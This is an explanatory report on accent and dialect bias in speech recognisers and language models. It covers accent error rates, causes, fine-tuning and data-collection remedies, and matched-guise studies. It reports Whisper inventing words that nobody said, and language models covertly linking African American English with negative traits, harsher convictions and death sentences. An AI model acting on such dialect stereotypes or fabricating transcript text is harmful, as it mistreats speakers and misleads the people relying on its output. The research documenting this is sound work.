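All nine models tested on Common Voice made the most errors on Indian and African accents. Wav2vec2 had an error rate of 25.2 percent for Indian accents and 11.8 percent for Canadian ones, a difference of 13.4 points. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had error rates of 7.8 and 4.6 percent, a difference of 3.2 points.

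The largest version of Whisper did worse on Indian accents than the smallest version, getting 19.0 percent of words wrong compared with 17.6 percent. It got 3.6 percent wrong for Canadian accents. About half of its mistakes on Indian accents were words it had added. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and replaced a sentence about police officers with "the 1st day of the 1st day of", repeated over and over. The first transcript is perhaps more worrying, because a reader would have no reason to suspect it.

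Noise can also widen a small gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise to clean recordings, the larger Qwen3-ASR model's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents, from 4.6 to 3.9 percent.

On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that language models don't widen racial gaps, based on the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. That ratio was 2.3 for the larger Granite model, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for the three versions of Whisper. But it was 3.5 for Canary-Qwen and 3.7 for the smaller Qwen3-ASR, both higher than the largest Whisper's. I think adding a language model has no consistent effect on the gap. The models were also trained on different recordings, so it is hard to tell whether the language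 model caused any of these differences.

Fair-Speech calls for some caution because the largest Whisper made fewer than half as many errors with people whose first language was Mandarin (3.8 percent) as with people whose first language was English (8.2 percent). Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the large share of Black and Native American speakers in the English group. That can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper also got 9.4 percent of words wrong for white speakers and only 3.3 percent for Asian speakers. The groups may differ in how they made their recordings as well as in how they speak.

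### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap between two error rates can be absolute (one rate minus the other) or relative (one rate divided by the other). The following figures come from the Fair-Speech results of Ginjala and colleagues, and the gaps compare only Black and white speakers.

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.6 times |
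| Whisper, largest version | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points | 1.1 times |
| Granite-Speech, larger version | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points | 1.6 times |
| Canary-Qwen | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3-ASR, larger version | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.0 times |

Between wav2vec2 and Qwen3-ASR, the absolute gap fell by almost two thirds, while the relative gap nearly doubled. In a 100-word message, wav2vec2 would get about 15 more words wrong for a Black speaker than for a white speaker, and Qwen3-ASR would get about six more wrong. But the Black speaker now has three times as many mistakes to correct as the white speaker, up from 1.6 times. Claims that the gap has narrowed and that it has widened can therefore both be true, depending on which measure is used.

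I don't think either measure is the correct one. The absolute gap more closely reflects the extra work a speaker has to do. The relative gap better shows who has benefited most from progress, but it becomes very sensitive when one group's error rate approaches zero.

Both measures can mislead without the error rates themselves. Qwen3-ASR transcribes Black speakers more accurately than Whisper does, yet Whisper looks much fairer to them by either measure, mainly because it does badly with white speakers too. The difference between Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers is small enough to be chance.

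### Current commercial systems

Companies rarely publish error rates by accent, so most of the evidence about commercial products comes from outside tests. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, by Ayllon, Baird and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume AI (2026), tested 40 commercial and open recognisers on speech from online videos. Among the systems with a reported gap between native and non-native accents, the gap was smallest for ElevenLabs' Scribe, at 2.15 points, and largest for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, at 8.04 points.

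Many of the systems did worst on speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people use English alongside other languages. The ten best recognisers got between 6.6 and 13.0 percent of these speakers' words wrong, compared with 4.4 to 7.0 percent for native accents. The accent test contained only ten clips for each of 23 accents, about an hour of speech in total. That is enough to show a broad difference between large groups, but not to rank individual accents.

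The error rates in the African test by Ashungafac and colleagues were much higher. On sentences read aloud, many of them medical, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe got 25 percent of words wrong, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 27 percent, Microsoft's Azure 28 percent and Amazon's service 33 percent. On short recordings full of African names, numbers and spoken commands, the same four got 36 to 52 percent of words wrong. These were 2025 products, and later versions may do better.

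A model from Intron had the lowest error rate on the read sentences, 12 percent. Intron ran the test, sells the model, and had trained it on African English. The result at least suggests that the recordings weren't impossible to transcribe. However, the test had no comparison group, such as Americans reading the same medical sentences. Whisper's largest version got 2 percent of words wrong on a standard set of audiobook recordings and 26 percent wrong on the African-accented sentences, but some of that difference must come from the vocabulary and the recording conditions.

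Speech recognition isn't always worse for regional accents. In a banking study by Haq and colleagues, Scottish speakers had lower error rates than southern English speakers with eight of the eleven recogniser set-ups, and the same rate with a ninth, averaged over quiet and noisy conditions. This differs from the study's introduction, which says that recognisers struggle with Scottish, Irish and Welsh accents. The large exception was a version of Qwen3-ASR that processed speech in one-second pieces and got 22 percent of words wrong for Scots and 13 percent for southern English speakers. The difference disappeared when the same model was given each whole recording before transcribing it. Each group had only about 23 speakers, who read prepared questions, so the results don't show that Scots have no trouble with voice assistants in general.

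*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation systems that included OpenAI's GPT‑Live, also found about the same error rate for messages with a mostly South Asian accent as for the other messages. This is weak evidence of equal treatment. A reader deliberately mixed accents across the 90 messages, and 16 of the 25 that sounded South Asian were recorded with a fan running, so nobody can separate the accent's effect from the fan's.

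### Whether people have the same difficulty

Some of the accuracy gap between accents might come from speech that is harder for anyone to understand. To check this, researchers need people to transcribe the same recordings. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026), a study from Northern Arizona University, did this with recordings of second-language English speakers.

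The researchers played three sets of recordings to Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. Two sets, with 12 and 60 samples, contained Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African accents. The third contained 40 spoken answers that speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish gave on the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. Five human experts also transcribed the third set. Accuracy varied with the speaker's first language for the assistants but not for the experts.

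This is evidence against the idea that the assistants were struggling with accents that everyone finds difficult. However, with only 40 recordings divided among four languages, a modest difference between the experts' results could easily go undetected. The experts may also have had far more practice with learners' speech than an ordinary listener. Still, if trained people can transcribe all four groups about equally well, the recordings contain enough information for a better recogniser to identify the words.

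### What errors do to a speaker's reputation

Kadoma and colleagues tested whether viewers hold speech recognition errors in automatic subtitles against the speaker. They took one-minute clips from four talks by Indian entrepreneurs and used AI voices to give each man either an Indian or an American accent. The 207 American participants each watched two clips with the same kind of accent, one with accurate subtitles and one with faulty ones.

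The faulty subtitles were real transcripts from Google Meet, which got almost a third of the words wrong on these clips. In one transcript, "So I left my corporate job" became "So I met my pocket job". Participants then rated the content of the talk, how clearly the speaker spoke, and how knowledgeable he seemed.

Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's average rating on a five-point scale from 3.98 to 3.48 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American one. Ratings of the content fell by about 0.3 to 0.5 points. Viewers heard the same audio with either set of subtitles, so they were marking the men down for errors in the subtitles. Other researchers had earlier found no such effect, but they compared different speakers, whose looks and manner may have obscured it.

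Accent made no difference to the ratings, whether or not the subtitles contained errors. Kadoma and colleagues had expected the Indian accent to be rated lower, but their American voices may not have been very convincing. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 was standard American English, a separate group of listeners gave them an average of 27, compared with 18 for the Indian voices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how viewers treat a strong difference in accent. Its main implication, an indirect one, is that if faulty subtitles lower every speaker's ratings, people whose accents cause more errors will be rated lower more often.

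### How users adapt

Speakers have to deal with most recognition errors alone. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed and interviewed 215 people about this between 2023 and 2025. The participants included mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native American speakers in Tucson.

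When a system failed to recognise their speech, 83 percent repeated themselves. In the three places where the questionnaire listed specific changes, 73 percent spoke louder, 71 percent slowed down and 67 percent enunciated more. Half of all participants said they stopped using the technology. Twenty-seven percent imitated the assistant's way of speaking.

Some participants described this as changing who they sounded like. "I put on my white voice when I use it," said one person on the Gulf Coast. Several blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

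Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of mainstream American speakers, and their participants included people who were easy to reach through a university or a conference of Black engineers. The percentages describe how these participants cope, but we can't tell from them how much of the effort is due to accent, because everyone sometimes repeats themselves to a voice assistant. An earlier experiment by Wenzel and colleagues compared Black and white participants. According to Kadoma and colleagues' summary, recognition errors left the Black participants more self-conscious and with lower self-esteem than the white participants.

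Having to adapt one's speech to a device can get in the way of practical tasks. Kadoma and colleagues also describe a study by Harrington and colleagues in which older Black adults had difficulty getting health information from a Google Home speaker and had to switch to another way of speaking for the device.

### Health care and justice

In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warns that recognition errors could lead to a misdiagnosis or put false information into a criminal case. Hospitals already use software that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes, and some American courtrooms use similar systems to transcribe proceedings. West's warning is plausible, but the article doesn't give an example of either harm. Some hospitals have people check the notes, which should catch some errors, though a missing "not" is easy to overlook.

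On the simulated Nigerian consultations, Ashungafac and colleagues found that services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft got between 27 and 39 percent of words wrong. Whisper can also invent text. Ginjala and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found invented passages in about 1 percent of its transcripts and judged 38 percent of those to be harmful. That study covered Whisper's transcripts in general, but the high rate of added words for Indian accents suggests that the risk may be higher for some speakers.

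Emergency calls could be particularly difficult. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling such calls in the Caribbean, cites a test in which Whisper had an error rate of 89 percent on Jamaican Patois. Patois has its own grammar and vocabulary, so this figure doesn't measure how well Whisper transcribes English spoken with a Jamaican accent. But the proposal also cites research suggesting that people under stress tend to revert to the variety they grew up with. A recogniser that normally transcribes a caller well might therefore do much worse when the same person calls in an emergency.

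## Why recognition fails on some accents and what narrows the gap

A speech recogniser can miss words that people can make out. These errors can arise at several points between the microphone and the transcript, and a fix at one point may not help at another.

### From sound to words

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short slices. Each slice covers 20 milliseconds in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, according to Mojarad and Tang (2026) in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*. The model's encoder turns each slice into a list of numbers (768 in the versions they studied), which works like map coordinates. Slices of the vowel in "pen" should land close together and away from slices of the vowel in "pin". The decoder then turns these positions into text, with the help of a language model in newer systems.

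How an encoder represents a sound depends on whose recordings it learned from. In one labelled version of Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, almost 70 percent of the English recordings are labelled "United States English" and about 25 percent "England English", according to *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025). All other accents of English make up the remaining 5 percent or so.

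A recogniser with few examples to learn from may place a speaker's vowel between two categories and choose the wrong one. It may also mistake a shortened word for a different word. Many speakers of African American English and other dialects drop the last consonant of "test". The result, "tes", is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten" (Mojarad and Tang, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*).

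Dropping a final consonant or saying "-in" for "-ing" raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate by about two to four percentage points in 34 hours of interviews with Black residents of Washington, DC, recorded in the late 1960s. Adding a language model cut the number of target words the system got wrong from 12,734 to 8,283, but the shortened forms still raised the error rate by at least as much. This language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so an ordinary one would probably have helped less.

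A language model can also replace unusual speech with a common phrase, as with the sea monkeys, and silence in a recording can make this worse. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of the recordings' length, the smallest Whisper model's error rate more than quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian ones. Still, language models can't be the only cause, because wav2vec2 had wide gaps between accents without one.

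Ginjala and colleagues suspect that some systems compress the audio too heavily before the language model receives it. Among three models of roughly similar size, the error rate for the worst-served accent was 1.8 times that for the best-served one with light compression, 2.0 times with medium compression and 3.3 times with heavy compression. Across ethnic groups, however, the ratio was smaller with heavy compression than with light compression. The models also learned from different recordings, so compression is a plausible but unproven cause of accent gaps.

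The encoder's output may still carry information about a consonant the speaker dropped. Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied words such as "want" and "hand" in which speakers had dropped the final t or d. They trained a classifier on the encoder's output for the remaining n, and it could identify the missing consonant. A better decoder might be able to use this information too. But the encoder's output for each slice of audio also reflects the surrounding speech, so the classifier may partly have been recognising whole words.

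### Eleven features in the Pacific Northwest

Scott and colleagues tried to connect errors to particular pronunciations. They used word lists read by 16 people from Washington State, who were African American, white, Mexican American or Yakama (a Native American people). Linguists had marked eleven features in the recordings:

- keeping "cot" and "caught" distinct
- pronouncing "pen" like "pin"
- pronouncing "fool" like "full"
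- pronouncing "feel" like "fill"
- flattening the vowel of "time" to "tahm"
- dropping the r in "car"
- saying "dis" for "this"
- saying "wif" for "with"
- leaving off the t in "test"
- ending "had" with a t sound
- replacing the d in "side" with a catch in the throat, or with nothing

The paper reports error counts for three of these. The table adds up the counts for the four commercial recognisers, from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM.

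| Errors on words where the speaker... | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept "cot" and "caught" distinct | 18 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| pronounced "pen" like "pin" | 12 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| left off a final consonant | 6 | 12 | 10 | 31 |
| All errors | 6,305 | 4,951 | 10,050 | 9,530 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that vowels are the main source of the extra errors for African American speakers, though the pattern varies by product. On words like "caught", Google's recogniser made five errors with African American speakers and one with white speakers, while Apple's made six and five respectively. On words like "pen", Apple's and Google's recognisers each made four errors with African American speakers and one with white speakers, but IBM's made two with African American speakers and three with white speakers. For Yakama speakers, dropped consonants caused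 the most trouble in all four systems.

A recogniser trained mainly on people who pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike may make errors on speakers who distinguish them. In recordings of such people, the vowel doesn't indicate the spelling, so the recogniser may not use the difference even when a speaker makes it clearly.

The counts are far too small to support the paper's conclusion. The three features coincide with 36 of the 6,305 errors for African American speakers and 26 of the 4,951 for white speakers, about half a percent in each group. Other pronunciation differences may explain many of the remaining errors, but these counts can't show that they do.

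The paper's second argument is that error rates fall by 42 to 54 percent when measured sound by sound instead of word by word. Almost any near miss would produce a drop like this. For example, "cot" for "caught" counts as a completely wrong word, but two of its three sounds are right.

### Shifted sounds and scattered sounds

Suppose one kitchen scale always reads 50 grams too high, and another is off by up to 50 grams in either direction. A cook who knows about the first scale's error can subtract 50 grams to get the right weight, but no fixed correction will help with the second.

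A recogniser can misplace speech sounds in two ways. The error is systematic if one group's "pen" vowels all land close together, but in the area the decoder assigns to "pin". A decoder that learned the group's own vowel positions would get them right. The error is random if the vowels centre on the right spot but spread so widely that many fall on the "pin" side. Moving the boundary between the two vowels would then correct some "pens" but cause some "pins" to be misrecognised.

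To find out which is more common, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, tested six speech encoders on recordings of 951 people. They trained simple classifiers to identify speech sounds from the encoders' output, some on a single group and others on an equal mix of groups, with the same total number of speakers. If a group's sounds are shifted, a classifier trained on that group alone should identify them better than one trained on the mix.

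Training the classifier on a group's own speech mostly didn't improve accuracy for that group. Latino, Asian and native speakers benefited slightly at some layers, mainly the early ones, which are poor at identifying sounds anyway. African American speakers and children didn't benefit. In the layers that worked best, accuracy was highest for native speakers, white speakers and adults, regardless of which group the classifier was trained on.

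Herron and colleagues then measured the scatter directly by taking 30 examples of each sound from each speaker and calculating how far each example lay from the three most similar ones. African American speakers' sounds were more scattered than white speakers', and children's were more scattered than adults'. By the final layers, Latino and Asian speakers' sounds were also more scattered than native speakers'. The more scattered a sound was, the more often the classifiers got it wrong.

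The study therefore finds both kinds of error, with scatter probably the bigger obstacle. But some of the scatter may not come from the encoders. Software located each sound in the recordings, and if it was less accurate for some accents, their sounds would look more scattered than they are. A speaker who sometimes drops the t in "test" could also appear to have a very variable t. Only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label, so the comparison between Black and white speakers uses only a small part of the data.

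Many remedies are designed for shifted sounds rather than scattered ones. They train a recogniser either to learn where each accent's sounds lie or to ignore the accent altogether. Scattered sounds need training that pulls different examples of the same sound closer together. Herron and colleagues suggest ways to do this but did not test them.

### More speakers, more hours or more accents

Developers with a limited budget have to decide whom to record and for how long. Yong and colleagues compared the options by training a recogniser on small amounts of speech in three languages, then testing it on accents absent from the training data. They trained the English version on American speakers and tested it on second-language speakers with six different first languages. They trained the Spanish and Mandarin versions on speakers from one region and tested them on speakers from other regions.

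The table shows character error rates, which count wrong characters instead of wrong words. The total amount of training speech is the same within each row.

| Language | Training speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Recording more people, each for less time, worked better in all three languages. Extending the recordings of a single American speaker to as much as 40 hours improved results for American speech, but the error rate for second-language speakers stayed at about 20 percent. With several speakers, longer recordings from each of them did help.

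Adding accents to the training data made little difference. In English, the researchers replaced up to four of 20 American speakers with one person each from places such as Ireland and New Zealand. Errors fell slightly at first and then rose again. The added speakers all had English as a first language, while the test used speakers of languages such as Hindi and Vietnamese. The experiment therefore shows that a few Irish or Canadian voices don't prepare a recogniser for Hindi-accented English, but it didn't test whether recordings of Hindi speakers would.

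### Fine-tuning on accented speech

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of recordings, has produced the largest measured gains. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) used the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus, about 40 hours of conversation, and sorted the speakers into 26 accent groups. Fine-tuning reduced the average word error rate of Whisper's large version from 58.3 to 26.7 percent. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 114 to 30.1 points.

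The 114-point gap means that at least one group's original error rate was above 100 percent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come because Whisper generated fewer words that nobody said, or because it learned how the corpus transcribes casual conversation, rather than because it recognized accents better.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average error over all recordings, so the groups with the most recordings count most. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two common alternatives. One adds a penalty for unfairness:

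total loss = recognition loss + λ × unfairness

Here "loss" is the number that training is meant to reduce, and a larger λ gives more weight to fairness. The other alternative minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

Swain and colleagues combined the worst-group method with ordinary training and two other techniques. Whisper's average error rate fell further, from 26.7 to 24.1 percent, but the gap between the best and worst groups was 30.8 points, slightly wider than with ordinary fine-tuning. The worst-group method alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both measures. For the large version of Meta's SeamlessM4T, the combination narrowed the gap to 37.6 points, from 43.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. One of the simpler techniques, which discourages overconfident predictions, narrowed it to 28.5 points and gave a lower average error rate than the combination.

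Training on accented recordings doesn't help if they differ too much from the speech the system has to transcribe. *PAREDA* (2026) tested Whisper on discussions of language technology research by people with several accents. Fine-tuning the large version on GLOBE, the labelled collection drawn from Common Voice, raised its error rate from 15.4 to 16.4 percent. Further fine-tuning on the research discussions lowered the rate to 4.9 percent. Much of that gain probably came from learning the vocabulary and conversational style.

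Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it already does well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned a small Whisper model on 24 second-language speakers. Its error rate fell from 13.8 to 12.2 percent for second-language speakers but rose from 5.8 to 7.9 percent for native speakers reading audiobooks. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the model got worse at recognizing native speakers.

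### Hiding the accent from the model

If a recogniser performs differently depending on how people sound, removing that information might help. In adversarial training, developers attach a classifier trained to identify the speaker or accent from the encoder's output. They then adjust the encoder so that the classifier fails while transcription still works.

Herron and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning that strengthens information about the speaker's identity in the middle layers and removes it near the end. Except in the earliest layers, it made no reliable difference to how accurately classifiers identified any group's sounds. The scatter hardly changed either, and the tiny improvements were for white speakers, native speakers and adults. This would be expected if scatter is the main problem, because removing information about the speaker does not make a sound more consistent. Ordinary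 fine-tuning had also removed most of this information by the final layers, so there was little left to remove.

The method hid individual identity rather than accent, so the result doesn't rule out every variant. But the failure is consistent with a companion study, *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026), which measured recognition from each layer of eight encoders and found differences between groups from the first layers. The differences were close to their largest in the layers best for recognition. Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor the adversarial method reduced them much.

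One encoder trained only on French still did worse with second-language speakers of English. Its original training included no English, so a shortage of these speakers there can't be the reason. However, the simple decoder the researchers added was trained on English recordings, and an imbalance in those could have contributed. Some groups' speech may also vary more from one occasion to the next, which would make it harder for any model to learn.

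### Separate components for each accent

Another option is to leave the original model alone and add a small component for each accent. Bagat and colleagues did this with six accents, training each component only on speakers with that accent. When the recogniser doesn't know a user's accent, it uses the average of all six:

W = W₀ + (1/6) × (C₁ + C₂ + ... + C₆)

W₀ is the original model's internal settings, which stay fixed, and each C is the adjustment learned for one accent. The average adjustment can be merged into the original settings, so the finished system runs no more slowly than the original model.

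With a further shared adjustment in the decoder, this reduced the error rate for second-language speakers from 13.8 to 11.8 percent and left native speech almost unchanged, at 5.8 percent. A single component trained on all the accents reached 12.3 percent, so separating the accents removed only about one more error per 200 words, although it also better preserved accuracy on native speech.

Using only the component that matches the speaker, such as the Hindi component for a Hindi speaker, worked less well than averaging all six. The best results came from giving the matching component half the weight and dividing the rest among the others. *PAREDA* found something similar when it fine-tuned the smallest Whisper model. The model's error rate on Indian speakers was 12.6 percent after training on Indian speakers alone and 11.9 percent after training on every accent. With so few recordings per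 accent, adding examples from other accents seems to help more than matching the speaker's accent exactly.

### Adapting to one user

People get used to an unfamiliar speaker quickly. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speech language model can do the same without further training. They gave Microsoft's Phi-4 up to 12 recordings with correct transcripts, about 50 seconds of speech in total, before asking it to transcribe a new recording. Examples from the same speaker helped most. An assistant could collect them by asking a new user to read a dozen sentences aloud.

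On average, the 12 examples reduced errors by 19.7 percent, but very unevenly. In a collection of mostly American speakers, the error rate fell from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. For second-language speakers reading similar sentences, it fell only from 6.5 to 6.2 percent, which widened the gap between the two collections from 4.0 to 4.6 percentage points. In that second group, the rate for native Mandarin speakers rose from 7.4 to 7.7 percent. Most of the much larger gain among Spanish speakers living in the United States came from one person, whose error rate fell from 64 to 41 percent.

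Too few examples could make recognition worse. With just one, the error rate for second-language speakers jumped to 10.5 percent. In this test the method helped most where it was least needed, though it might still be valuable for someone whose speech is recognised very poorly.

### Collecting speech from communities

Most of these remedies need recordings of people whom existing collections leave out. The best-known effort for African American English is Project Elevate Black Voices, which Google and Howard University, a historically Black university, announced in 2023. The researchers collected 600 hours of speech from people in 32 states, according to Howard. Heldreth (2023) wrote in the announcement, *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, that the university would own the recordings and decide who may license them.

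Pay for speakers varies widely. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of Nigerian speech, paid each participant 15 dollars for about 250 sentences, or about six cents a sentence. Its creators consider this a fair local rate. Translators on the same project earned 50 cents a sentence. For *Saar-Voice* (2026), speakers of a German dialect volunteered about an hour each without pay. Unpaid work may be reasonable for a university project that records a local dialect, but it is harder to defend when a company will sell the product.

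Projects that pay speakers also need to know who they are. The Kenyan project *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) used phone numbers and identity details only to make payments and labelled the recordings with random numbers. Even without names, the recordings may still identify speakers by their voices. In their companion study, Herron and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could identify individual speakers from the early layers of encoders used for speech recognition. Anyone with another recording of a participant might be able to match it to the one in the dataset.

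Consent is similarly difficult because participants can't foresee every use of their speech. *Saar-Voice* lets people withdraw at any time, but deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) asks who owns a cloned voice and who controls a model trained on somebody's speech, but leaves both questions open. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, found that arrangements for community consent and control remain underdeveloped.

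The worry about surveillance has a precedent, although it doesn't involve data collected to study accents. Securus, which provides phone service to American prisons, trained an AI model on years of prisoners' calls to detect planned crimes. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, prisoners knew that the company recorded their calls but probably didn't know it might use the recordings to train AI. Securus charged prisoners for the calls and didn't pay them for the data.

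Some collections try to prevent such uses through their terms. *NaijaS2ST* forbids attempts to identify its speakers, and the South African project *Swivuriso* (2025) reports safeguards against voice cloning and biometric profiling. Terms of use are hard to enforce once copies of the files circulate. Recording each person only briefly, as the data study by Yong and colleagues would suggest, also offers little protection, because cloning software can work from a short sample.

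Howard University restricts access to the recordings instead. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that only Google and historically Black colleges and universities with specific projects can currently use them. This protects participants more than a public download would, but other companies can't use the recordings to improve their recognisers, and most outside researchers can't use them to check whether Google's have improved.

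## How AI systems score speakers with different accents

Researchers first adapted the matched-guise test for text-only language models. Because these models don't process speech, the researchers varied dialect instead of accent, writing the same message with different grammar, vocabulary and spelling.

### Matched guises in writing

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues introduced matched guise probing in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". They showed the model a tweet and, without mentioning race, asked it to complete a sentence such as "A person who says this is...".

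The researchers didn't need the model to write an insult. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could compare the probability of "lazy" after each version of the tweet. For a trait x and n pairs of tweets, the score is:

association(x) = (1/n) × the sum over all pairs of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | Standard American English) ]

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the African American English version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. If the word is equally likely after both versions, the pair contributes zero.

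Hofmann's team found that five families of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy". The team took its list of traits from studies, starting in 1933, that asked Princeton students about ethnic groups. The models' associations were more negative than any views of African Americans recorded in those studies.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about Black people, the newer models mostly produced favourable adjectives. The researchers call this overt stereotyping and the reaction to dialect covert stereotyping. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and inoffensive, had improved the overt answers but not removed the covert associations. People who write or rate training examples can easily recognise an insult about a named group, but they rarely see the same message in two dialects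 side by side.

When the team then asked for decisions, the models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, often ones that don't need a degree. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. In a murder case where the choice was between life imprisonment and death, they chose death 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

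No court decides a murder case from a defendant's tweet, which is irrelevant to the charge, and a careful system would refuse to answer. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's decision when it has no other information. An employer's model would also have a CV and several answers, which might weaken the effect.

### Comparing two people directly

Hofmann's team showed models one text at a time, but employers usually compare applicants with each other. Kondapally and colleagues tested models both ways, using 2,019 pairs of texts. Each pair contained a tweet and a crowd worker's rewrite of it in standard English. The tweets came from a collection that an earlier team had filtered for a very high probability of African American authorship.

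LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, all released in 2024, rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, arranged in opposing pairs such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers kept the most frequent score. The standard versions scored higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The differences grew when both versions of a tweet appeared in one prompt.

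Kondapally and colleagues measured the size of the difference with Cohen's d:

d = average difference within pairs / standard deviation of those differences

For example, if standard tweets score 0.4 points higher for intelligence on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, d is 0.5. If the standard deviation fell to 0.5, d would rise to 0.8 with the same 0.4-point gap. This could happen if a model's preference is more consistent when it sees both tweets together. The researchers therefore also measured the score differences themselves.

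For an applicant, the consistency of a preference between accents matters as well as its size. If an employer interviews only the top-ranked person on a shortlist, a tiny preference that always favors the same accent would decide every tie.

Telling the model which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's results, but the two tests differ. Hofmann's team named a racial group without giving a sample of its speech, which encourages a polite, general answer. Kondapally's team labeled the dialect of a particular tweet and asked the model to score it.

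The crowd workers may also have changed more than the dialect. Someone rewriting an angry tweet in standard English might tone it down, and a model would then be right to rate the original as ruder. This is a bigger problem for traits such as politeness than for intelligence.

The researchers tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning the models to give both tweets in a pair the standard tweet's original scores. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they rated them side by side. An employer who checked a fine-tuned model one applicant at a time could therefore miss the remaining bias.

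### Race, prestige and manner of speaking

African American English and Standard American English differ both in who speaks them and in prestige, so comparing them can't show which difference a model responds to. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Both have mostly Black speakers, but Nigerian schools and employers favour the standard variety.

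*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes an experiment in which Abdullah and Orji tested ten models with public weights. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four language varieties. They had the models judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate, to see whether bias changes as the relationship gets closer. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady", and collected more than half a million scores. They found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

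Orji says that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". Only the dialect varies in the prompt, but that doesn't explain why it would affect the score. Models are trained on far less Nigerian Pidgin than American English, so a model may give a sentence a poor score because it only partly interprets it, without any stereotype about the writer. Experiments with human listeners also had difficulty separating prejudice from the effort of understanding.

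A model can also mark people down for habits of speech unrelated to dialect grammar. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models on simulated job interviews, using 100 questions with matched answers. The models systematically gave lower scores to answers with hedges such as "I think", even when the content was equivalent. Hedging is more common in some groups than in others, and an accurate transcript preserves it, so even a text-only interviewer can disadvantage the groups that hedge more.

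### How interview and language-test software works

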